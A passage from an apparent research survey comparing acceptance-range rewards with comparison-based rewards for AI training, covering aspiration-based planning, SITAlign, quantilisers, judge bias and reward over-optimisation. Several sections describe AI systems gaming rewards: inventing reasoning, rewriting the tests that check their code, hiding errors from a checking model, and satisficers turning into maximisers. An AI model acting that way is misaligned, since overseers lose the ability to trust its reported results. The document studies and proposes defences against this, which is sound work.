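Unlike the other two objectives, the target for the average applies to the system's behaviour as a whole, so no single summary can meet or miss it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can plan to meet such a target over several successive decisions.

In their design, the user chooses one or more measures instead of a reward, such as the number of apples bought and the money spent. The user also specifies an *aspiration set*, which contains every combination of expected totals they would accept. One of their examples is a request for ten apples or oranges in any mixture, at no more than €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning that if two combinations are acceptable, so is every combination on the straight line between them.

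The system also needs a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each result of each action. From this it works out which expected totals are *feasible*, meaning that some plan could reach them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It works backwards from the end of the task to estimate the feasible totals for every situation and action. For one measure these form an interval. For two measures the design uses a triangle, whose corners are the results of three reference plans.
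2. It picks one candidate action freely, and a few others that would move the expected totals in different directions.
3. It gives each candidate its own aspiration set. This is a copy of the current set, shifted and, if necessary, shrunk until it fits inside what that action can achieve.
4. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the mixture of their sets stays inside the current set. Within that limit, it makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
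5. It draws an action, carries it out and observes the new situation. It gives this situation a set too, shifted and shrunk so that the average over everything that could have happened stays inside the action's set.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the task ends.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals then fall inside the original aspiration set. They reason backwards from the last decision, showing that if it meets its own set on average, so does the decision before it, and so on back to the start. The proof assumes that the model is correct, the original set contains something feasible, and the system can never return to an earlier situation.

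Computing time per decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and moderately with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long finding suitable reference plans takes, but in simulations the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures.

### A two-step example

*Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post about an earlier version of this design, describes a robot that goes shopping for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with a probability of 2/3. At the market it can buy one pack of three apples or two packs. These are the averages it can reach:

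| First action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

The post's example uses an exact target of 2.5 apples. Suppose instead that the household accepts any average from 2 to 3.

In the first decision, public transport can achieve any average from 2 to 4, which covers the whole acceptable range. If the robot picks it, the range doesn't need to shift, and the robot can set off without considering anything else.

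If the robot arrives too late, it goes home with nothing, so it has to aim higher when it does reach the market. The middle of the household's range, 2.5, is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. The new middle is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. Keeping the width of one apple gives a new range of 3.25 to 4.25. The average over all trips is then between 2/3 × 3.25 = 2.17 and 2/3 × 4.25 = 2.83, which is within the original range of 2 to 3.

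In the second decision, one pack is slightly too little for the new range and two packs are too many, so the robot has to choose randomly between them. If its free choice is one pack, it picks one pack with probability 11/12, the highest the range allows. The average at the market is then 11/12 × 3 + 1/12 × 6 = 3.25 apples, and the average over all trips is 2.17.

If the robot had picked walking first, it would have raised the range to 3 to 4 apples. To bring the average back down, it would then have walked with probability 3/4 and stayed home otherwise.

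### When the average is right and the outcomes are wrong

The robot meets its target on average, but a third of its trips bring home no apples and about 6% bring home six. An average can be acceptable even when no single outcome is. The last system in the first table averages 115 words, the centre of the range, yet it never writes a summary the reader would accept.

The post on aspiration-based designs gives a more alarming case, in which someone asks a powerful system to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. A simple way to achieve any feasible average is to toss a weighted coin once and then either maximise or minimise the measure. The system could therefore meet its target exactly, on average, by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

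Keeping the average inside a range is enough when one outcome can make up for another. A household that eats 21 apples a week and keeps a few in reserve can make up for a small shopping trip with a larger one the next week. But a reader who gets 20 words today isn't helped by getting 210 tomorrow. Limits on average harm, such as the one in Safe RLHF, have the same weakness, because harmless responses can offset a harmful one in the average.

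One remedy is to change the measure. Dima and colleagues point out that a measure can be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that its average is the event's probability. A developer could score summaries of 80 to 150 words as 1 and all others as 0, then require an average of at least 0.95. The last two systems in the table would then fail, with averages of 0.9 and 0. The same method can cap the probability of something harmful.

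Another remedy is to limit the spread of outcomes as well as the average. The household might ask for an average stock of 26 apples, a standard deviation of no more than 3, and at most a 5% chance of having fewer than 10. Dima and colleagues show how to calculate the spread a plan would produce, but they treat the spread as one consideration in choosing actions, and their guarantee doesn't cover it.

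Measuring events also helps with ranges that have a gap. A reader might accept a 50-word abstract or a 300-word summary, but nothing in between. A convex set of average lengths that includes 50 and 300 must also include 175. Measuring whether the reader would accept the summary avoids this problem.

### Maximising one reward while others stay above a threshold

Developers of language models usually want more than an answer inside a range. They may want the most helpful answer that is also harmless enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to this problem with a method called SITAlign. It works while the model is writing, without any further training, so different users can have different thresholds. For two rewards, the objective at each step is:

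maximise E[Q₁] − β × KL subject to E[Q₂] ≥ threshold

Here Q₁ is the helpfulness score that the finished answer would be expected to get if it continued with a particular token, and Q₂ is the same for harmlessness. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. For each new token, SITAlign does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate tokens from the original model.
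2. For each candidate, it estimates both scores by letting a model finish the answer and scoring the results.
3. It calculates a weight λ for the harmlessness score. This is a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but SITAlign uses an approximate formula because searching for the exact value at every token would take too long.
4. It multiplies each candidate's original probability by exp((Q₁ + λQ₂) / β), rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token.

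Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, β is 1, and the threshold for harmlessness is −12. The first candidate scores 3 for helpfulness and −16 for harmlessness, and the second scores 2 and −8. With λ = 0, the system picks the first candidate 73% of the time, and the average harmlessness is −13.8, below the threshold. With λ = 0.125, both candidates have a combined score of 1, so the system picks each half the time and the average harmlessness is exactly −12. It still picks the first candidate, which scores −16, half the time because the threshold applies only to the average.

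As in training, the best weight is the one that just meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* confirmed this for Llama and Qwen models that generated several answers and kept the one with the highest combined score.

### Where SITAlign's threshold came from

The case for using a threshold rests on a small experiment. The researchers had a language model, Zephyr-7B-β, write 20 answers to each test prompt, and used a reward model to score them for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bands and asked GPT-4 whether the answers in each band were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, and the researchers concluded that raising the score further is often unnecessary.

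The threshold of −12 comes from one reward model's scale and another model's verdicts, not from asking people where an answer becomes acceptable. It would not apply to a different reward model. The researchers suggest that human feedback could refine it. Somebody also has to decide whether it is enough for about 90% of answers above the threshold to be harmless. Nearly one harmful answer in ten may be tolerable if the harm is mild rudeness, but not if it is instructions for making a weapon.

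The main tests paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness to the original text. The researchers set each threshold so that the answers won or tied against the original model's about half the time on the second goal, with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which maximises a weighted combination of the rewards. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's in the first test and about 10% higher in the second.

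However, MOD did better on the second goals. SITAlign traded harmlessness above the threshold for helpfulness, as designed. That trade is an improvement only if the threshold is in the right place. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

SITAlign also sets no upper limit on helpfulness. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the other reward above a threshold, so errors in the helpfulness score can still distort its outputs. The researchers leave open whether their approach reduces over-optimisation.

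### A limited goal can still reward extreme effort

A system that gets a reward of 1 inside a range and 0 outside may still do more than necessary, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that gets 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars earns nothing extra, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance, so a sufficiently capable system might use enormous resources to become slightly more certain.

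This hardly matters for the length of a summary, because a program can count the words. It matters more if the reward depends on whether the reader will be satisfied. A system could then keep asking the reader for confirmation, since each reply makes success a little more certain.

Penalising effort helps. Raising the probability of landing inside the range from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to the expected reward, so a system that loses 0.001 for each extra question would stop asking. But the developer has to penalise every kind of effort that might do harm, because the system can still use any kind left out without losing reward. A deadline also helps, because nothing the system does afterwards can affect the result, though it doesn't limit what the system does before then.

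The developer could instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. The system may then stop early, but it doesn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. Arbital adds that this goal might also allow the system to replace itself with a maximiser, or to build one to do the job. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* discusses the same problem.

An upper limit rules out some of these plans. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes an agent that must keep its expected score between two bounds. It generally can't become a maximiser of that score, because the result might be too high. But if there is no uncertainty, it can become a maximiser of a different quantity, which is 1 when the score is in range and 0 when it isn't. The pink-car problem then returns as soon as the system has doubts about the result.

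The position of the range also matters, because a range near the top of what is possible gives the developer little protection. In one of the post's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and chooses one as its score. Choosing at random gives an average score of 1/2, and always choosing the higher number gives 2/3, which is the best possible average. The agent can meet a narrow range around 1/2 by choosing at random, but to meet a narrow range around 2/3 it has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser.

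### Something has to choose among acceptable plans

A vast number of possible summaries are between 80 and 150 words long. The range alone gives no reason to choose a clear summary over a confusing one, so the system's behaviour depends on the rule used to choose among them.

Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of options instead of taking the best one. Suppose that one in every 10,000 ordinary options would be disastrous. Even if all the disastrous options score in the best 1%, the quantiliser would pick one at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might pick one every time. If one in 100 options were disastrous, they could fill the whole group and the protection would disappear. A quantiliser also tends to miss very good results that would ordinarily be extremely unlikely.

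Dima and colleagues use the freedom in their design to favour safer actions. Their criteria include how unpredictable the system could make its surroundings if it tried or malfunctioned, and how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as the way people do the task. They advise against minimising any of these scores, because that would bring back the problems of maximising. Instead, they make safer actions more likely and leave some of the choice to chance.

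Criteria that look sensible, such as a preference for small changes, can still produce extreme behaviour. Suppose a robot must gain 14 apples in seven days and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it applies that preference one day at a time, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and then has to pick the maximum of six on each of the last two. To avoid this, the criterion has to take later days into account, which requires more computation and a good model of what will happen.

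### When no plan fits every range

People can also set ranges that are impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a reader wants a summary of at most 150 words that covers all 12 findings of a report, and each finding takes 20 words to explain. The shortest complete summary would be 240 words.

The objectives handle this conflict differently. If the reward is 1 only when a summary meets both requirements, every summary scores 0 and the system has nothing to learn from. With distance penalties, the system finds a compromise that depends on the size of the penalties. If a summary loses 1 point for each extra word and 5 for each missing finding, the highest-scoring summary stays within the limit and covers seven findings. If it loses 30 for each missing finding instead, the highest-scoring summary covers all 12 and runs to 240 words. In either case, the reader might never learn that the requirements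 conflicted.

SITAlign doesn't check whether its thresholds can all be met together, so it would also produce an answer. The aspiration-based design can detect the problem before the system acts, because the aspiration set and the feasible set don't overlap. It can't decide which limit to relax, so the system would have to ask the reader whether to leave out five findings or write 90 more words.

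## Whether range-based objectives are harder to exploit

Objectives built from ranges may be harder to exploit than objectives built from comparisons, mainly because a system gains nothing by going beyond the range. But people use "exploit" for two problems. A system can win a judge's approval with a feature unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. Training can also raise a reward so far that the outputs get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers have studied both problems, though almost never with acceptance ranges collected from people.

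### Irrelevant features that change a verdict

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily an irrelevant feature changes a verdict. Their judges were four language models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge assessed pairs of chatbot answers in two ways, by picking the better one and by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the answer that the judge had liked less, changing its tone but not its facts. They counted a flip whenever the judge now favoured the rewritten answer:

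| What the rewriting added | Comparisons that flipped | Scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

A flip isn't always a mistake, because nobody had established which answer was better. The scores may also have flipped less often just because they were coarse, since a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will rarely flip. In a second test, both answers followed a set of formatting instructions and differed only in style. The judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called only 2% to 7% of the comparisons a tie.

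Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also made assertive answers that broke one or more instructions, which a program could check. The two larger judges' accuracy fell sharply when they compared such an answer with a correct one, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed when they scored the answers separately. Developers could use this weakness to climb a leaderboard. Three low-ranked chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons when their answers were made more assertive, and rose less in one based on scores.

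Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They used 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary chatbot answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

| Judge | Misleading pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring |
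|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 52% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 68% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 69% | 52% |

Scoring did better than comparing on the misleading pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, scoring was only 2 points better on the misleading pairs and 17 points worse on the ordinary ones. Current judges are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the weakness of comparisons on misleading pairs may have shrunk further.

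The researchers also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. This suggested having the judge assess each answer on its own before comparing them with both assessments in view. With this method, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36% to 54% on the misleading pairs and stayed at 61% on the ordinary pairs.

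All the judges in both studies were language models, and they gave scores, not ranges. Acceptance judgements might share scores' resistance to style, since a person can also make them about one output alone. But people may not behave like these judges. In the cases that Bansal and colleagues examined, people paid more attention to accuracy when comparing than when rating, so comparing protected them better against a superficial feature.

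### What happens when training pushes a reward too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provides the standard measurements of over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. In each case the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

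They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, this formula predicted the true reward:

true reward = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the system's behaviour. The number α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The true reward peaks at d = α / 2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it changes as follows:

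| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best-scoring of 60,000 answers is then barely better than choosing the best-scoring of 4. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

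More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, and did not raise the true reward the system could reach at a given distance from the original model.

These curves probably understate the problem, because they measure the errors a reward model makes in copying its labels but not any difference between the labels and what people want.

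### The argument for ranges, step by step

The case for ranges as a protection against over-optimisation depends on five claims:

1. The harm comes from pushing a proxy past the point where it tracks human judgement.
2. A range removes the incentive to push that far.
3. People can state the range correctly.
4. The quantity that the range limits is a faithful measure of what people care about.
5. Few of the outcomes inside the range are bad.

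A system trained on a range should be safer than one that maximises a reward learned from comparisons, provided all five assumptions are true. If any is false, the system trained on a range may still produce bad outcomes while receiving its full reward.

### When pushing further does harm

The over-optimisation curves support the first claim, but not every faulty proxy behaves this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so no amount of optimisation does harm.

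Random errors in the reward score need not cause true reward to decline as the score rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a proof for the case where true rewards and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve. If errors vary as much as true rewards do, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above has an expected true reward 4 points above. Raising the score still helps, though by less than the increase in score, so a ceiling would only prevent improvements. The observed declines must have come from some other kind of error.

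A system can also exploit a proxy without pushing it far. Wahi describes a small prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt led the system to use vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects. The new prompt would still have met a target pass rate of 75% to 85%.

A range helps most when a proxy is accurate at moderate scores and misleading at extreme ones. Summary length is one such proxy, since 150 words is usually better than 40, but 400 is worse than either if the reader wanted something short.

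### What a ceiling on the reward does

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how removing the incentive could work. A system writes output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that only C has. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward.

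Training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward / t) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller t means stronger training. The last column caps every reward at 0.5:

| Strength of training | Share of C, no ceiling | Average acceptability, no ceiling | Average acceptability, ceiling of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| t = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| t = 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
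| t = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Without a ceiling, mild training helps but strong training does harm. With the ceiling, A and C get the same reward, so training doesn't favor C over A, and C stays rare.

The ceiling has to be set at the right level. At t = 0.02, a ceiling of 0.6 leaves C with a higher reward than A, and average acceptability falls to 0.67. A ceiling of 0.3 gives all three outputs the same reward, so training changes nothing. The protection also depends on C being rare before training. If the system had originally written C as often as A, about half of its outputs would be C even with the best ceiling.

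### Experiments with targets and ceilings

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried a similar idea on a real language model in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two rewards, one for sharing words and phrasing with the line a person had written, and one for having the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety.

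A reward's *proxy point* is the value at which it stops being useful. To find it, researchers trained the model on one reward at a time and noted where the evaluation score began to fall. Because the two rewards in the experiment affect each other, they also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores for different combinations of the two and took its highest point. Targets found this way worked better than those found separately.

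The researchers then compared several objectives that used these targets:

- *Hit both targets exactly while staying close to the original model.* This gave the best final results.
- *Reach at least both targets while staying close to the original model.* This did almost as well, but one reward drifted past its target.
- *Maximise both rewards without exceeding either target.* This did less well than the other two, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.
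- *Penalise any distance from the targets, with no other goal.* This also did less well than the first two.

The third objective is closest to simply putting a ceiling on a reward, yet it was not among the best. Both of the successful objectives gave the system something else to do once it had reached its targets, which was to stay like the original model. An acceptance range might need a similar second goal. (The targets also apply to the average over many replies, so single replies could still miss them badly.)

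The results also depended on how accurate the targets were. When targets were 10% too low, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score, and when they were 10% too high, it over-optimised. The best method was also more stable than ordinary training when both ran for three times as long as planned.

Finding the right targets took ten training runs. The researchers later automated the search within a single longer run, which saved a lot of computing time. Both approaches need repeated access to the true evaluation, which in practice would mean pausing training and asking people to judge new outputs. Developers would need these extra judgements whatever kind of question produced the original rewards.

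Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limited the reward in a different way. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score of each new answer, r, with the score of a reference answer from the original model:

new reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_reference)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. It is always between 0 and 1, however high the original score. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with several treatments of the reward. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with answers from the model before reinforcement learning, so 50% is a draw:

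| Treatment of the reward | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on the unmodified reward severely degraded the model, and PAR prevented this. In a separate test, capping the reward at a fixed value also reduced the damage, and lower caps reduced it more.

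Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely. This may be because its limits follow the running average and so rise with the scores, though rescaling also has moving limits and worked well. The researchers conclude that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first, and then flatten gradually.

PAR also weakens the incentive to increase the original reward, but does not remove it. At the reference score, the PAR reward rises at a rate of about 0.25 per point of the original reward. The rate falls to about 0.018 four points above the reference score and about 0.0003 eight points above it. Inside an acceptance range, the rate would be zero.

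Part of PAR's benefit may have little to do with incentives. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. PAR had a smaller effect with a training method that has no critic. This instability may therefore partly explain the severe failure without PAR, and a range might or might not prevent it.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a simple cap on the reward reduced exploitation but treated excellent answers the same as acceptable ones. The results were sometimes worse than with no cap.

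### Whether people can set the limit

Researchers or algorithms chose the limits in all of these experiments. Readers could not easily have chosen them, because a proxy point depends on where a reward model's errors begin, and readers have no way of knowing that. They do know roughly how long a summary may be, so they can supply a limit on something visible, such as length or cost, but the developer has to find the limit on a learned score by testing.

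Even for visible quantities, anchoring can make people's stated limits wrong, and a system often settles right on the limit. If the limit is a little too high, the damage is usually small. For example, the system writes 160 words instead of 400. A wrong range still caps an error that would otherwise be unlimited, which is an advantage for length but not for a drug dose, where a small excess could be dangerous.

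### What a range leaves unmeasured

A system can't easily fake the length of a summary, but length is only part of what the reader wants. A 100-word summary that contains a false figure still earns the full reward for length.

The same weakness appears in a reward that developers already use widely. When they train models on mathematics and programming, they often give 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, so a system gains nothing by doing more than passing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems exploit this reward anyway. Some guess an answer and invent the reasoning behind it, and others rewrite the tests that are supposed to check their code.

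The survey explains this with what it calls the *proxy compression hypothesis*. Human goals have many aspects, and a reward reduces them to one number or verdict. Very different behaviours, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one that reaches the right answer, then receive the same reward, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce.

A serious objection to the claim that ranges make a system safe is that a range deliberately enlarges the set of equally rewarded behaviours. This does no harm when the system can easily reach the range honestly. A summariser can easily write 100 words, for example, so it gains nothing by cheating. When the honest route is hard, a fake result earns the same reward as a real one and may take less effort. If a developer asks an AI research assistant for reports with zero to two factual errors, as counted by another model, hiding errors from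 that model may be easier than avoiding them.

Adding more ranges can make an objective harder to exploit. If limits on length, missing points and false statements each independently rejected 80% of bad summaries, only 0.8% would pass all three. But a fluent, plausible mistake that passes one check is likely to pass another, so the true share would be higher. A program can count words, but recognising a false statement usually takes a trained model, which is another proxy with its own errors.

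### Whether the question or the coverage does the work

Suppose readers compare pairs of summaries of 60, 90 and 120 words, and 73% choose the longer one when the lengths differ by 30 words. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 30 extra words are worth one point. If the reward model extends this linear trend, it scores a 400-word summary (400 − 120) / 30, or 9.3, points higher than a 120-word one. The formula then predicts that 99.99% of readers would choose the 400-word summary, although no reader has seen one that long.

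A range of 80 to 150 words stops this at once. But so does one more pair. Suppose the developer also asks readers to compare 120 words with 300, and 88% choose the shorter summary. A straight line can no longer fit the answers. A simple curve fits them closely:

r(x) = x/15 − x²/5400

Here x is the number of words. This curve predicts that 76% will choose 90 words over 60 and 70% will choose 120 over 90, both close to the 73% observed in each case. It also predicts that 88% will choose 120 over 300, as observed. It peaks at 180 words, and a 400-word summary now scores 8.3 points less than a 120-word one.

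The extra pair therefore prevents most of the damage without changing the type of question, though 180 words is still 30 more than the reader would accept. The developer could learn this by adding a pair with a 180-word option, but the range gives the limit directly.

A question about acceptance can have the same gap. If the developer asks only how short is too short and the answer is 80 words, a 400-word summary passes. The range question works here because it requires the developer to also ask how long is too long.

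*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that coverage matters. The researchers separated the answers a language model produced during training into those that resembled the reward model's training data and those that contained something the data did not support. The reward model picked the better answer 75.9% of the time in the first group and 58.1% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. As training went on, the language model produced more of the unsupported answers. The researchers propose penalising only those answers. They criticise limits on the maximum reward, like those of Moskovitz and colleagues, for keeping a system too close to where it started.

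Developers have several other ways to reduce exploitation while still asking for comparisons:

- *Correct a few important errors.* *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward that a person wrote and uses preferences to fix the places where it goes wrong. On benchmark tasks known for reward hacking, this did much better than learning a whole reward from preferences.
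- *Train several reward models.* Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, a quarter of which had the wrong label. When they judged each answer by the lowest of the five scores, best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 answers. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty.
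- *Ask again during training.* People can compare the system's latest outputs, and the developer can retrain the reward model on their answers. Under simplifying assumptions, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that dividing training into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final true reward.

New comparisons can also reveal problems that a developer did not anticipate, whereas a developer must know what to measure before asking for a range. For example, people who compare a summariser's new summaries with older ones may notice that it has started flattering its readers, which a limit on length would not detect.

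### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained one system on people's acceptance ranges and another on their comparisons, then optimised both hard enough to see which fails first. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, but not acceptance ranges. Whitfill and Slocum collected preferences stated as amounts of money and tested whether these lead to a better model, but not whether the model withstands stronger optimisation.

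In the closest work, *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), people marked single AI-generated videos as pass or fail on specific points, such as whether a body was deformed or an object moved in a physically possible way. When five people tried both this format and pairwise comparison, they agreed on 77% of the pass/fail labels and 55% of the comparisons. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 for the labels and 0.35 for the comparisons. The studies of paintings and image captions found the opposite. Specific faults may be easier than overall quality to judge one video at a time.

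The training method treats these labels much like an acceptance range. Every video that passes counts as better than every video that fails, and all the passes count as equally good. An ordinary reward model that learns only from pairs with a winner can give a few passing videos extremely high scores because of some irrelevant feature, and a system can then learn to imitate those videos. Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs of passing videos and train the model to predict a 50% chance that each is the better one. The error on such a pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both videos have the same reward, and rises to 1.13 when the rewards are two points apart. The researchers report that this brought the scores of passing videos closer together and reduced reward hacking.

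This is encouraging evidence for treating acceptable outcomes as equal, and the labels came from people. But a pass mark is a single threshold, and the developer could also have collected ties by asking people for comparisons, so the benefit may come from the training formula rather than the question people answered.

A direct test would need at least three groups of people, each given the same amount of time. The first would compare ordinary summaries of 60 to 120 words, the second would compare summaries of 20 to 400 words, and the third would state acceptance ranges after seeing the same wide selection as the second. The developer would train a summariser on each group's answers at several training strengths, and other readers would judge the results without knowing which group's answers had been used. If the second and third summarisers performed equally well as training grew stronger,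 the wider coverage of lengths would explain the advantage of ranges. If the third did better, the advantage would come from the ranges themselves.
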